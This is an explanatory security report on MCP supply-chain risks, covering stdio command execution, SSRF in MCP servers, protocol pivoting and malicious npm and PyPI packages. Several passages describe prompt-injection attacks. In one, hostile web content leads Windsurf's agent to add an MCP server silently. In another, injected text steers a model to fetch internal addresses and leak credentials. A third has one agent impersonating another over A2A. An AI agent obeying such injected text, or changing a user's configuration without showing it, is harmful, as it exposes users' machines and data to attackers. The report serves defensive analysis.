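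### What OX Security reported

Under the local (stdio) transport, the host's configuration names a program to start and the arguments to pass to it. For the railway timetable server, these might be the Python interpreter and the name of the server's code file. The SDK starts the program and tries to open an MCP session with it. If the program is not an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but by then the program has already run.

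OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* (15 April 2026) called this a systemic vulnerability at the core of MCP. The danger depends on who can influence the configuration. If a laptop's owner writes it, there is no added risk, because the owner can already run any program on the laptop. But if a web application has a form for adding MCP servers and passes whatever a visitor types to the SDK, the visitor can name a program and the SDK will start it on the application's computer with the application's permissions. An attacker could then read the application's databases and any access keys it holds.

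OX Security found the same behaviour in every official SDK, including those for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust. Libraries built on the SDKs inherited it. OX traced the configuration through LangChain's MCP adapter and FastMCP, a library for building MCP software, and found that both pass it on unchanged. A developer could therefore expose the function that starts programs without calling it directly. OX also objected that the code contains no warning to developers about the risk.

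The research began in November 2025, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, and OX first contacted Anthropic in January 2026. Nine days later Anthropic updated its security guidance to tell developers to use stdio adapters with caution. OX replied that this fixed nothing. Before publishing, OX also made more than 30 disclosures to affected projects. The makers of Langflow, an open-source tool from IBM for building agents, received a report on 11 January and acknowledged it only on 18 March, after repeated messages. OX says it told Anthropic it intended to publish and that Anthropic did not object.

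### The affected products

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* names 14 products, mostly tools for building agents or chatbots, whose configuration outsiders could reach in several ways. Twelve of the products have CVE numbers.

| How an outsider reached the configuration | Products and CVE numbers |
|---|---|
| A form or network request that needed no login | Agent Zero (CVE-2026-30624), Fay (CVE-2026-30618), GPT Researcher (CVE-2025-65720), Jaaz (CVE-2026-30616), Langchain-Chatchat (CVE-2026-30617), Langflow (none assigned) |
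| An ordinary user account | Bisheng (CVE-2026-33224), LangBot (CVE-2026-54449), LiteLLM (CVE-2026-30623) |
| The arguments of a program on the product's approved list | Flowise (CVE-2026-40933), Upsonic (CVE-2026-30625) |
| A request for the local transport, which the product's web page did not offer | DocsGPT (CVE-2026-26015), Letta (none assigned) |
| Hostile web content that a coding agent read | Windsurf (CVE-2026-30615) |

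Requiring a login gave limited protection. Bisheng lets anyone register, so an attacker could create an account. LiteLLM, which passes requests from applications to many different models, required a real account, but an ordinary user could run programs on a machine that served everyone.

OX's summary of its findings advertises ten CVEs, but its table contains only nine different numbers because it mistakenly gives CVE-2026-33224 to both Bisheng and Jaaz. OX's full advisory assigns CVE-2026-30616 to Jaaz, and *CVE-2026-30616* (2026) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, confirms this. The number for Agent Zero also matches the public record in GCVE's *CVE-2026-30624* (2026). The evidence linking CVE-2026-33224 to Bisheng is weaker. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46955* (2026), a vulnerability tracker entry, gives no product or severity for that number and mentions Bisheng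 only in a quoted passage that lists OX's findings.

The severity ratings also differ. OX calls the Jaaz flaw critical, while INCIBE rates it 7.3 out of 10, or high. The assessment in OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-30616* (2026) lists exploitation as "none" but the attack as automatable. The assessment for mcp-remote lists that attack as not automatable. The difference makes sense because an attacker can search the internet for exposed copies of Jaaz and send a request to each, but has to wait for an mcp-remote user to make a connection. For Agent Zero, the record includes a forecast from EPSS, a statistical model. In June 2026, EPSS estimated a 0.3% chance that attackers would exploit the flaw in the next 30 days, close to the middle of the range for all known flaws.

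Each project had to make its own repairs. OX marked three of the ten entries in its summary as patched (LiteLLM, Bisheng and DocsGPT). Upsonic had added a warning, and for the other six OX said only that it had reported the flaw. VentureBeat reported in May that Flowise had shipped a fix.

### Live services and Windsurf

OX ran its own commands on six live services, which VentureBeat says had paying customers. OX's advisory names two of them, DocsGPT and Letta, a platform for building agents with long-term memory. Their web pages offered only remote ways of connecting to an MCP server, but the software behind the pages still accepted requests for the local transport. OX could therefore alter a request on its way to the service so that it named a program to start. Both companies have since fixed their hosted services.

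These tests are better evidence than a demonstration on a researcher's laptop because they show that companies had made the mistake in systems that customers used. There is no evidence from the tests that any customer was harmed, since OX ran the commands itself and reported no earlier break-in at the six services. The damage a real attacker could do would vary. Some companies that rejected OX's reports said they run such programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access. OX agreed that this keeps an attacker away from other customers' data but said the attacker could still steal computing power, for example to mine cryptocurrency.

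Windsurf runs on the developer's own machine and has no web form to abuse, but its agent could edit the file that lists the user's MCP servers. In OX's demonstration, the victim copied a harmless-looking prompt from a hostile website. When Windsurf fetched the same site, it received different content containing a prompt injection. The agent then added a server to the file without showing the user the change, and Windsurf immediately started the program named in the new entry.

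OX calls this a "zero-click" attack. The user did visit a site and copy a prompt, but never had to approve anything. OX found related weaknesses in Cursor, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, though these tools ask the user at least once before changing the file. Their makers did not consider this a vulnerability, because the user had allowed the change. That is reasonable if the user can see what the change will do, but OX says a user may approve it without knowing the file's new contents, and VentureBeat argues that this isn't informed consent. As of 1 May 2026, VentureBeat had no confirmation that Windsurf had fixed its flaw.

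### What the large numbers count

OX's headline figures were 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 vulnerable servers. According to VentureBeat, OX counted about 7,000 servers on public internet addresses with the local transport active and extrapolated the larger number from them. OX therefore inferred about 193,000 of the 200,000 servers, or more than 96%. VentureBeat calls the figure an estimate near the beginning of its article but writes at the end that OX "documented" 200,000 servers.

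Even the 7,000 may include many servers that nobody could attack in this way. A server with the local transport active is vulnerable only if an outsider can influence which program it starts. An outsider can't do that if the developer wrote a fixed configuration and the application never changes it. VentureBeat's warning that anyone using the default local transport is exposed is therefore too broad. The estimate could also be too low, because a scan of public addresses can't find applications on company networks, where an employee or an intruder might reach them.

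OX found over 915 copies of Langflow on the public internet, and the attack it described on Langflow needed no login. This figure is therefore much closer to a count of possible targets, though it doesn't account for any protection that individual operators had added.

The download figure is an even poorer measure of the number of victims, since many of the applications behind the 150 million downloads may use only fixed configurations or remote servers. It is more useful for estimating how many projects a change to the SDKs might eventually reach.

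### Should the SDK refuse?

Anthropic's position is known mainly at second hand. VentureBeat points out that "expected" is the only word Anthropic has put on the record. According to OX's account of the correspondence, Anthropic's fuller position is that the transport has secure defaults and that developers are responsible for checking what they pass to it.

The argument is still serious. A local server is a program, so a transport that connects to local servers has to start programs. The SDK receives only a program name and some arguments, so it cannot determine whether they came from the machine's owner or a stranger, or whether the program is harmless. Most programming languages have a standard function that starts a named program, and when a web application passes a stranger's text to it, people normally blame the application. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's position is that anyone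 who can write to the configuration already has permission to run programs on that machine.

The assumption behind the transport holds on a laptop with one user, and MCP began with a desktop app that started small programs for its owner. But many of the products on OX's list are web applications, where the assumption often fails because the person adding a server doesn't own the machine. It also failed in Windsurf, where an agent added a server on a stranger's instructions.

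OX replied that developers had shown they couldn't be relied on to notice this. It proposed several changes to the SDKs and said any one of them would instantly protect every project downstream. The proposals would have quite different effects.

An allow-list would limit the SDK to approved programs, so an attacker could not directly name an arbitrary one, but OX's research shows that this protection can be weak. Flowise, a visual tool for building AI applications, and Upsonic, a framework for agents, already had such lists. OX got around both because some of the approved programs can run other commands given in their arguments. Removing those programs from the list would block a large share of legitimate servers, which need them to start. Even a list containing only Python would allow any Python program, so an allow-list has to cover the arguments as well as the program's name.

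A manifest is a fixed list of complete entries, each with a program and its exact arguments, and users can choose only from the list. It would have stopped the attacks through web forms and altered requests, as long as those forms could not add entries to it. It would not have helped in Windsurf if the agent could edit the manifest, and it does not protect against a listed server that later becomes malicious. The main drawback is that someone has to add each new server to the list before anyone can use it, which would frustrate a developer who tries several in an afternoon. Products that let customers connect any local server would have to drop that feature, though they could still offer remote servers, which do not require the product to start a program.

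OX also suggested a milder change, which would require developers to set an option marked as unsafe before passing arbitrary programs to the SDK. Existing applications would break only until their developers set the option, and reviewers could search the code for it. The change would help developers who had not realised that a configuration form could run programs, but it would do less for a product like Flowise, whose developers knew about the risk and did not fully block it.

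None of these changes would take effect immediately, because each application would have to adopt the new SDK version, and a strict change would give some developers a reason to stay on the old one. OX is right, however, that a change in the SDK would reach LangChain's adapter and FastMCP without either being redesigned. It would also protect new projects from the start, including those whose developers would otherwise repeat the mistake, which more than a dozen separate repairs to existing projects cannot do.

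Outside experts have mostly sided with OX. Kevin Curran, a professor of cybersecurity at Ulster University, told Infosecurity Magazine that the research exposed "a shocking gap in the security of foundational AI infrastructure". Carter Rees, head of AI work at the software company Reputation, argued in VentureBeat that when so many independent products fail in the same way, it no longer makes sense to call it a developer's mistake. He also called Anthropic's updated guidance a meaningful step. Merritt Baer, chief security officer at the AI security company Enkrypt AI, had warned in January that MCP was shipping with insecure defaults. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published a note supporting OX's findings.

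Several software makers gave the same answer as Anthropic, according to replies collected in flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a critical blog post. LangChain said application developers must check input from untrusted sources. The FastMCP project said the transport starts a program by design, as the specification requires. Cursor said its users have to accept the edit. Google called the behaviour in Gemini CLI a known issue and planned no fix in the near term. The post treats this agreement as a sign that nobody had thought hard about the threat. The answer may equally be the natural one for people who build such software, though all four would have had work to do if they had accepted OX's view.

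Independent support for Anthropic is harder to find. The closest comes from Penligent, a security vendor, which says the danger lies in the path from untrusted content to the function that starts programs, not in the transport itself. But Penligent also stresses that this path becomes a target in products that are open to the internet, serve many customers or can edit local configuration files. OX has a commercial interest too, since it sells software that detects this pattern and announced new features for that software along with the research.

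The two positions are compatible on the facts, since the SDK works as intended and many developers used it unsafely. The dispute is over whether a library should make a common mistake harder when doing so inconveniences people who use it correctly. The number of products involved is good evidence that written advice was not enough, and adding an option marked as unsafe seems like little work compared with the repairs already made. But the failures at Flowise and Upsonic are equally good evidence that a simple filter in the SDK would not solve the problem.

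The classification also affects what security tools can detect. OX lists no CVE for the SDKs' behaviour. Tools that match software versions to known flaws can find an old copy of mcp-remote or LiteLLM, but they have no CVE number to match when a company's own application uses the SDK unsafely.

### Langflow in October 2026

Langflow had the pattern that OX described, and IBM later fixed at least one flaw of that kind. In July 2026 IBM (2026) disclosed CVE-2026-7755, which affected Langflow versions 1.0.0 to 1.10.0. Those versions started programs from MCP configuration files without fully checking them. In August, IBM's *Langflow is affected by security vulnerabilities in Model Context Protocol features* reported further weaknesses in how Langflow checked MCP commands and configurations and controlled access to them.

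A more serious bulletin followed on 28 October. It covered four flaws in every release from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026). Two scored 9.8 out of 10 and could be exploited without an account. CVE-2026-93680 let an attacker bypass authentication, and CVE-2026-110186 let an attacker run code on the server. The other two required an account. One could make Langflow's built-in assistant produce components that ran commands, and the other exposed poorly protected credentials.

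IBM described one of the flaws as "unauthenticated remote code execution exploitable through model context protocol tool enumeration". Tool enumeration is the ordinary step of a client asking a server for its list of tools. Here Langflow was the server, because it can offer its users' workflows as tools to other AI applications. OX had described the reverse, in which Langflow was the host and started a local server. So although both reports concern MCP and Langflow, the October bulletin is poor evidence about the local transport or the official SDKs.

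The weakness seems to have been mainly in Langflow's own login system. Its automatic login gives every visitor administrator powers without a password. The setting was still on by default in version 1.12.8, although a note in the code warned that it "bypasses authentication and should only be used in development environments". IBM described another of the four flaws as an incomplete fix to a control on automatic login. A public module for Metasploit, a widely used security testing toolkit, shows what MCP contributed. The module connects to Langflow's MCP address without credentials and lists the available tools, but does not run code on the server.

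*MCP as the New Attack Surface* (Trent, 2026) combines the two critical flaws into one attack, in which an intruder obtains an administrator's session through automatic login, uses the MCP tools to create a workflow containing new code, and has Langflow run it. This is plausible, since running custom code is one of Langflow's normal features. However, the sequence is Trent's inference, and The Hacker News notes that IBM did not say whether servers with automatic login turned off are vulnerable. If they are not, MCP was mostly a convenient tool for an intruder whom Langflow had already logged in.

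Attackers have done damage through Langflow, but the known cases involve flaws other than the two critical ones from October. When CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, updated its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 30 October, the catalogue included six earlier Langflow flaws but neither of those two. Trent reports that criminals used one of the six, a missing login check (CVE-2025-3248), in ransomware campaigns. Arghire (2026), in *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability*, described attacks in progress on 1 September through CVE-2026-0768, which let outsiders run Python code without an account.

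The only complete fix for the October flaws is version 1.13.0, which turns automatic login off by default. IBM offered no workaround for servers that could not yet upgrade. Operators who relied on automatic login have to set up their account for password sign-in before they upgrade, or they may be locked out. Langflow warns in its documentation against reinstalling the program to regain access, because this can permanently delete their workflows.

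## The same request-forgery flaw in unrelated organisations' servers

In May 2026 Syed Anas Mohiuddin, an independent security researcher, argued that one common flaw in MCP servers was structural and could not be traced to a shared faulty library. He predicted that, if he was right, teams with no code or owner in common would all produce it.

According to *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026), five organisations had fixed reported instances of the flaw by October: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate (DINUM) and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia. Mohiuddin called this "the moment the May argument stopped being a guess". The five cases are good evidence that the flaw recurs without shared code, but they don't show that MCP makes it more common.

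### How a server fetches the wrong address

Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is a flaw that lets an outsider choose where a server sends its requests. Suppose a company runs an MCP server with a tool that fetches a web page and returns its text. The agent supplies the address, and the server sends the request from inside the company's network, so it can reach machines that a firewall hides from the public, such as an internal wiki. On a rented cloud machine, it can often reach the metadata service, an internal address from which programs collect temporary access keys. If the server doesn't check where the address leads, anyone who can influence the agent can use the server to reach these places.

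The attacker often needs no direct access to the agent, because a prompt injection in a web page or an email may be enough. CraftedSignal's *Server-Side Request Forgery in mcp-webresearch (CVE-2026-65056)* (2026) describes a server that checked an address's protocol but accepted addresses on private networks. Injected text could lead the model to request a private address, and the server's browser would open it and return the contents, including any credentials, to the model's context. Another tool could then send that data out.

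*Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems* (Syed, 2026) explains why simple checks fail. Mohiuddin wrote it, under the name Anas Mohiuddin Syed, as an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the body that develops internet standards. In DNS rebinding, a site's name can lead to a public machine when the server checks it and to a private one when the server connects. A permitted site can also redirect the server to a forbidden one. Syed therefore tells developers to check the numerical address at the moment of connection and to repeat the check for every redirect. He also recommends that the operating system restrict where the server can connect, in case the server's own check fails.

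On 2 December 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) listed a flaw, rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity, in the functions that mcp-fetch-server uses to validate addresses. Version 1.2.0 fixes it, and OffSeq knew of no exploitation.

SSRF is much older than MCP. *Otto Support*, a series on agents by the security company Bishop Fox, calls it one of two "old web vulnerabilities in new packaging". Attackers also use it against other software. *Attackers Exploit Critical Flaw in MLflow* (Ahmed, 2026) reported attacks in August on MLflow, a platform for managing machine-learning work. The attacks used an SSRF flaw that could expose internal services and cloud credentials to people without an account.

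### Google's redirects and JPMorgan's two tools

Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases lets agents query databases and can also turn an ordinary web service into a tool. The operator chooses the service, and the agent can supply part of the path, which comes after the site's name in a web address. This looks safe because the agent doesn't choose the site.

According to MITRE's *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026), MCP Toolbox cleaned up the agent's input but followed redirects without restriction and did not check the destination's IP address. A crafted path could still make the chosen service redirect the request, and the toolbox would follow it to an internal machine or any site on the internet. A user who approved the call might have seen only the name of a familiar service.

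The flaw, CVE-2026-14540, affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. Google fixed it in version 1.5.0 on 18 June 2026, according to security vendor IONIX's page *CVE-2026-14540*. The new version guards against DNS rebinding and lets operators list allowed and blocked address ranges. The public CVE record, which credits Mohiuddin, followed on 31 July. CISA's assessment that day listed exploitation as "none" but the attack as automatable.

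Google rated the flaw 8.0 out of 10 (high) on the current version of the CVSS severity scale. exploitDog's *CVE-2026-14540* (2026) lists it at 6.1 (medium) on the older version. Google's score is based on serious harm to the toolbox itself and none to other systems, which is odd because the flaw lets an attacker reach them.

The same toolbox, whose first SSRF flaw came from following a redirect without checking it, had a second in a tool that fetches pages of health records. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-16481* (2026), this tool accepted a complete address from the client without validating it and could also leak credentials. The published severity score of 8.4 includes serious harm to other systems.

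In a simpler case, JPMorgan's open-source code included an MCP server for searching documentation, with two tools that fetched content. One checked the site's name against a list of approved sites, evidently because someone had recognised the danger, but the other fetched any address the caller supplied. An agent that could call both tools could avoid the check by using the second. Mohiuddin says JPMorgan's disclosure team confirmed the finding, which he describes as medium severity, and deployed a fix.

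Weaviate's fix limited the addresses in its Google module's settings to Google services. DINUM's server for France's open-data platform fetched addresses supplied by the platform's data publishers, so an attacker might not have needed to influence the agent at all. Google's case is the best documented because the company published a record of the flaw. Stanciuc credits Mohiuddin for the details of the JPMorgan and Weaviate fixes.

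According to Mohiuddin, five US federal MCP servers still had open findings on 6 October. One handles claims for the Department of Veterans Affairs. An open finding is weaker evidence of a flaw than a repair is, since an organisation that changes its code has usually accepted that the code was flawed. But if these findings are correct, the servers remain exposed until their operators repair them, and the fixes at Google and JPMorgan do not protect them.

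### Shared code and shared habits

Repeated flaws can come from shared code, where one patch installed everywhere would have prevented them all, or from a shared habit, where it would not. MCP has had SSRF flaws of both kinds. *MCP Security Research*, a researcher's blog, describes one in the official Python and TypeScript SDKs. A server that requires a login can give the client an address for details of how to log in, and the SDKs fetched that address without checking it. A malicious server could therefore make a user's machine send requests to places the server couldn't reach itself, though it would not see the replies. Claude Desktop and Claude Code were affected. Another flaw in shared code was in a security library for Spring AI, a toolkit for Java developers, which was vulnerable to SSRF in versions before 0.1.9.

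JPMorgan's server is the best evidence that the flaw comes from a shared habit rather than inherited code. The bank copied and adapted the component from an Amazon Web Services project, but the original never fetched an address supplied by the caller. JPMorgan's version added that unsafe step, so patching Amazon's project would not have removed it.

Teams that share no code may still have learned from the same sources. Networking libraries in many programming languages follow redirects by default. In Go, the language of Google's toolbox, the standard library follows up to ten redirects unless the developer sets another rule, so a developer can create this weakness by leaving the default unchanged. AI coding assistants may spread the same omission. The MCP project's collection of example servers may also spread it, since Syed cites three public reports of SSRF in one that fetches web pages.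 There is no evidence that any of the five organisations copied from the collection.

The MCP specification requires servers to validate their inputs, and Vulners' *CVE-2026-45609* describes the protections missing from the Spring AI library as "mandatory" under MCP's security documents. Mohiuddin's draft therefore goes too far when it partly blames the specification for containing no binding security requirements. His argument is stronger if he means that nothing in the protocol enforces these rules, since a server that fetches any address it receives can still exchange valid MCP messages.

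An official SDK could include a function that fetches web addresses safely. This would replace many small, unrelated risks with one shared risk, which seems worthwhile because the checks are hard to write and experts could review a single version closely.

### Protocol pivoting

Mohiuddin is also concerned about what he calls protocol pivoting, in which an attacker influences one agent and the instructions then pass from one trusted agent or protocol to another. In the draft's example, an agent reads hostile text and calls an MCP tool that reaches an internal service. It then passes a task to a second agent through A2A, the protocol for messages between agents. The second agent inherits the trust placed in the first and negotiates with an outside service under the first agent's identity.

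*Protocol Pivoting*, a preprint dated 24 May 2026, describes an attack in the other direction, in which a malicious agent impersonates a trusted one over A2A and gains influence over MCP tools. SSRF could be one step in such an attack, by giving the attacker access to an internal service, but the attack doesn't require it.

Security researchers had already described much of this as prompt injection. In *AI agents as attack pivots*, published in March, Schneider (2026) wrote that attackers exploit agents' autonomy and the fact that instructions and data reach a model through the same channel. The attacker can then use the agent's existing access to move between systems, which security researchers call lateral movement, without stealing a password or opening a new network connection. Schneider considers this a new form of lateral movement, but he attributes it to prompt injection rather than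 to a weakness in any particular protocol. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, had demonstrated a related attack in which one agent hides instructions for another in an ordinary A2A conversation. *Cross-protocol Attack Surface Analysis in Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026), also from March, examined weaknesses at the points where systems translate between protocols.

Ordinary prompt injection seems the better explanation for most of Mohiuddin's scenarios. They begin when a model follows hostile text, and the protocols mainly affect how far the attacker can go afterwards. Impersonation is an exception because it depends on one agent failing to verify another's identity, so a model that resisted every prompt injection could still accept a task from an impostor.

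The new term may still help designers notice that an agent receiving a task often can't tell where it came from. The draft cites no real attack that crossed protocols in this way and leaves the subject for further analysis. The five fixes don't provide an example either, because each concerned requests from a single server.

### Why five cases do not establish a rate

The prediction came true, but it probably would have even if MCP had no effect on how often developers make this mistake. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of both ordinary web services and MCP servers have the flaw, and that a researcher examines 200 MCP servers. The chance of finding at least five flawed servers is about 97%. If MCP doubled the rate to 10%, the chance would be almost 100%. Because these chances are so close, finding at least five gives very little reason to prefer either explanation.

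The estimated rate of the flaw also depends on how many servers the researcher examined to find the five cases. The table shows this rate for three possible totals, on the generous assumption that the researcher chose servers at random.

| Servers examined | Share with the flaw if five have it | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 19% to 81% |
| 100 | 5% | 1.6% to 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.2% to 1.2% |

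Google released its fix on 18 June, so Mohiuddin must have reported the flaw either before he made his prediction in May or within weeks afterwards. If he already knew about the flaw when he made the prediction, the case illustrates his argument but doesn't test it. He also searched for the confirming cases himself, and people looking for a particular flaw tend to choose servers likely to have it. However, the five cases are only those that owners had fixed, so he may have found more.

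His June draft doesn't supply the missing figures. It describes mcp-safeguard, a scanner he wrote to detect SSRF and other flaws, but he had tested it only on purpose-built servers and left tests on working deployments for later. The draft also cites MCPTox as evidence that such flaws are exploitable in practice, but MCPTox measured how often models followed poisoned tool descriptions, which is weak evidence of whether servers check the addresses they fetch.

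Larger scans give the share of scanned servers that are exposed, but no other rate to compare it with. For example, BlueRock Security found a similar exposure in 36.7% of more than 7,000 MCP servers, though CloudTweaks (2026) cautions that this isn't an industry-wide rate.

A fair test would randomly select MCP servers that fetch URLs before anyone had looked for flaws in them. The researcher would publish the result for every server, including the sound ones, and run the same checks on ordinary web services with similar features. Ideally, both groups would come from the same organisations and be about the same age, because a new service written in a hurry may be less safe whatever protocol it uses. The study would need about 430 services in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between flaw rates of 5% and 10% at the usual significance level.

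MCP could increase the total number of flaws even if the rates were equal. Many organisations that never let outsiders choose an address for their servers to fetch may now offer a tool that does. If the share of such features that are unsafe stays at 5% but MCP leads developers to build ten times as many features, there will be ten times as many unsafe ones. Measuring this would require counting such features in the same organisations before and after they adopted MCP. It would also help to record who can influence each address, since a flaw that only a company's own staff can reach is less dangerous than one that a stranger can reach by sending an email.

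## Malicious packages, and the precedent of npm and PyPI

A malicious package contains deliberately harmful code that victims install themselves, whereas an SSRF flaw is a mistake that an attacker still has to find and exploit. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The server, postmark-mcp, came from npm, the main public registry for JavaScript software. Criminals had already spent years putting malicious packages on npm and PyPI, its Python counterpart, and later attacks on users of agent tools have mostly reused the same methods.

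### The email server that kept copies

Postmark is a service that companies use to send emails such as invoices and password resets. It had published code on GitHub for an MCP server that lets AI assistants send emails through a customer's account. Postmark says it had not put the server on npm, so the name was available there. A developer with the account name phanpak copied the code and uploaded it to npm as postmark-mcp.

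Koi found that the first fifteen versions did only what the publisher promised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every email to an address the publisher controlled. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), the package's entry in a public vulnerability database, also lists 1.0.16 as the first harmful version.

The usual safeguards for agents would have done little here. The model called the tool with a recipient, a subject and some text, and a host that requested approval would have shown the user only those, because the server added the extra recipient afterwards. The tool description did not need to change, so a host that checked it for changes would have found nothing. Even a firewall that let the server contact only Postmark would have failed, because the copies left through Postmark's service as ordinary email.

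According to The Hacker News (2025), phanpak uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released version 1.0.16 on 17 September. Koi presented the fifteen good versions as a long period in which developers came to rely on the tool, but these dates suggest the period was much shorter. The version number made the two-day-old package look far more established than it was.

Koi estimated that the package stole 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% of these led to active use, giving 300 organisations, and assumed that each sent 10 to 50 emails a day. Koi admitted that it was guessing. The Hacker News put the package's total downloads at 1,643, and some of those must have been harmless versions. Others probably came from mirrors and security scanners, which fetch new npm releases automatically. If 100 such systems each fetched all sixteen versions,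 they would account for 1,600 downloads, leaving almost none for real users.

The number of victims could therefore be from a handful to a few hundred. Expert Insights' *AI-Assistant MCP Downloaded 1,500 Times Per Week Found Stealing Emails* also says the scope is unknown and may be smaller than Koi's estimate. Neither Koi nor Postmark gave a confirmed count. This was a real attack, unlike the tool-poisoning experiments earlier that year, but nobody has measured the harm it did.

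Koi published its findings on 25 September, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails*, eight days after the harmful release. The developer did not reply when Koi contacted him, but he deleted the package from npm. The deletion prevented new installations, but existing ones would keep copying emails until their owners removed them.

MCP contributed to the attack mainly by creating demand for the package. An ordinary JavaScript library for sending email could have contained the same line of code and stolen the same messages. But demand for MCP servers was growing faster than companies were publishing official ones, so a stranger could offer a plausible server for a well-known service before the company behind it did.

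### What npm and PyPI had already shown

Imitating a trusted name is one of the oldest tricks on package registries. On npm, an organisation can reserve a prefix for its packages, and the official MCP server for the Postgres database uses one. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) describes a package that imitated this server under a similar name with no prefix, mcp-server-postgres. Installing the package ran a program that sent out the computer's name.

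Attackers can also take over a package that users already trust. Aikido's *Keyv and friends compromised in npm supply chain attack* reported that on 4 August 2026, someone who had compromised a maintainer's GitHub account put malware into the data-storage library keyv and eight related npm packages. People who had used keyv safely for years had no reason to distrust the new version.

The harmful code may also be in a package that the user never chose. Most packages depend on others, which npm installs automatically. In 2018, an attacker persuaded the maintainer of event-stream, a popular npm package, to hand it over, then added a dependency containing code to steal from Bitcoin wallets. In *Small World with High Risks* (2019), Zimmermann, Staicu and colleagues found that installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, and that 391 maintainers could each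 affect more than 10,000 packages.

Those figures are several years old, but an MCP server distributed through npm has the same kind of dependencies. A company that reads every line of a server's own code may still have reviewed only a small part of the code it will run.

The Shai-Hulud worm, which appeared on npm in September 2025, automated the takeover of trusted packages. It searched each infected computer for credentials. If it found an npm publishing token, it added itself to other packages that the token's owner could update, and anyone who installed one of those could spread it further. CISA reported more than 500 compromised packages.

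A second wave of the worm in November 2025 reached a genuine MCP server. OSV's *MAL-2025-190909* (2025) lists three infected versions of the server from Postman, which makes software that developers use to test online services. The server's users had followed the usual advice to choose the official server from a known company. The worm spread through publishing rights on npm, so whether a package used MCP made no difference.

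Variants of the Shai-Hulud worm kept appearing in 2026. One hit MCP-themed packages on PyPI in June. In October, Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) reported that version 0.5.144 of the AI company Tensorlake's npm SDK contained the worm. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) reported that this variant could still republish itself in other packages.

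### MemTensor and the agent's memory

MemTensor develops MemOS, open-source software that gives AI agents a long-term memory. On 23 September 2026, attackers released malicious versions of two MemTensor packages: the MemOS package on PyPI and an npm plugin that connects MemOS to OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents. Zanki (2026) reported the attack the same day in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*.

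The Hacker News' *Compromised MemTensor Packages Deliver sckit Credential Stealer via npm and PyPI* (2026) reports that the attackers changed MemTensor's automated release process to obtain the company's publishing tokens, so they did not need a lookalike name. 林's *首波AI代理記憶體供應鏈攻擊現蹤 npm與PyPI平台遭蠕蟲入侵* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says they submitted the changes through a maintainer's GitHub account and that the attack took place between 02:23 and 05:55 UTC. Three versions of the npm plugin were malicious, with clean ones in between, possibly because the attackers were testing their code.

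The malware looked for credentials to cloud services, code repositories and package registries. In the npm plugin, it ran when OpenClaw's gateway started and each time the agent recalled a memory. The Python version ran as soon as another program loaded the package. Developers commonly defend against npm malware by turning off scripts that run at installation, but this would not have helped here because neither version depended on one.

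MCP had no reported part in this attack, but it mattered that the victims were running agents. At each memory recall, the plugin passed the user's prompt to the malware. An ordinary credential stealer takes what it finds on a computer when it runs, while this one could also follow what people were asking their agents to do. Prompts often contain customer details, unpublished code or even passwords.

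The malware could also publish itself in other packages, but 林 reported three days later that nobody had observed it spreading. There is no public count of victims. MemOS had about 11,500 stars on GitHub, but that is a poor guide to how many people installed the new versions within a few hours.

PyPI responded faster than npm. It had quarantined the MemOS project by the time The Hacker News published its article on 23 September, when the malicious npm versions were still available. An organisation that used both packages could not rely on PyPI's quarantine to protect it from the npm versions.

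### The altered Claude Code extension

The next case began with a leaked key at one of Cursor's suppliers. Cursor runs a marketplace for its editor that offers extensions from Open VSX, an open registry, and keeps copies in a cache for users to download. On 29 October 2026, an attacker placed altered copies of the extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in that cache. Open VSX itself never held them.

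Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, published on 13 November, traces the attack to an access key that Cursor had given to Fireworks, a company that helped it train and run models. Fireworks exposed the key, and the attacker used it to copy records of past sessions with Cursor's coding agent. A few of those records still contained credentials, which gave the attacker access to online tools used by Cursor. Those tools contained more credentials, and one of the stolen credentials opened the marketplace's cache.

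The altered extension ran when the editor started. People whose extensions updated automatically could have received it without doing anything, according to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026). The altered extension was available for about 11 hours. Cursor says at most 5,000 users could have received it, based on requests for the affected versions rather than a count of infected computers.

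According to Cursor's *Security notice*, the extension added a key that would let the attacker log in to the victim's computer, and tried to open a connection for that login. This failed on most computers because turning on the login service required administrator rights that the extension lacked. The extension still sent the attacker details of the machine. The Hacker News reported that these included the names, but not the contents, of settings that appeared to hold passwords or access keys, and that nobody had observed the attacker installing further malware.

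Cursor removed the extension, closed and rebuilt the marketplace, and had the attacker's server taken offline. It could do this for every user at once, but it could not clean their computers. Uninstalling the extension left the attacker's key and some background scripts in place, so users had to run a separate clean-up program. Cursor's first notice listed only version 2.1.313 as malicious, and its update two weeks later added 2.1.312. Users of 2.1.312 who had checked only their version number against the first notice might have wrongly concluded that they were safe.

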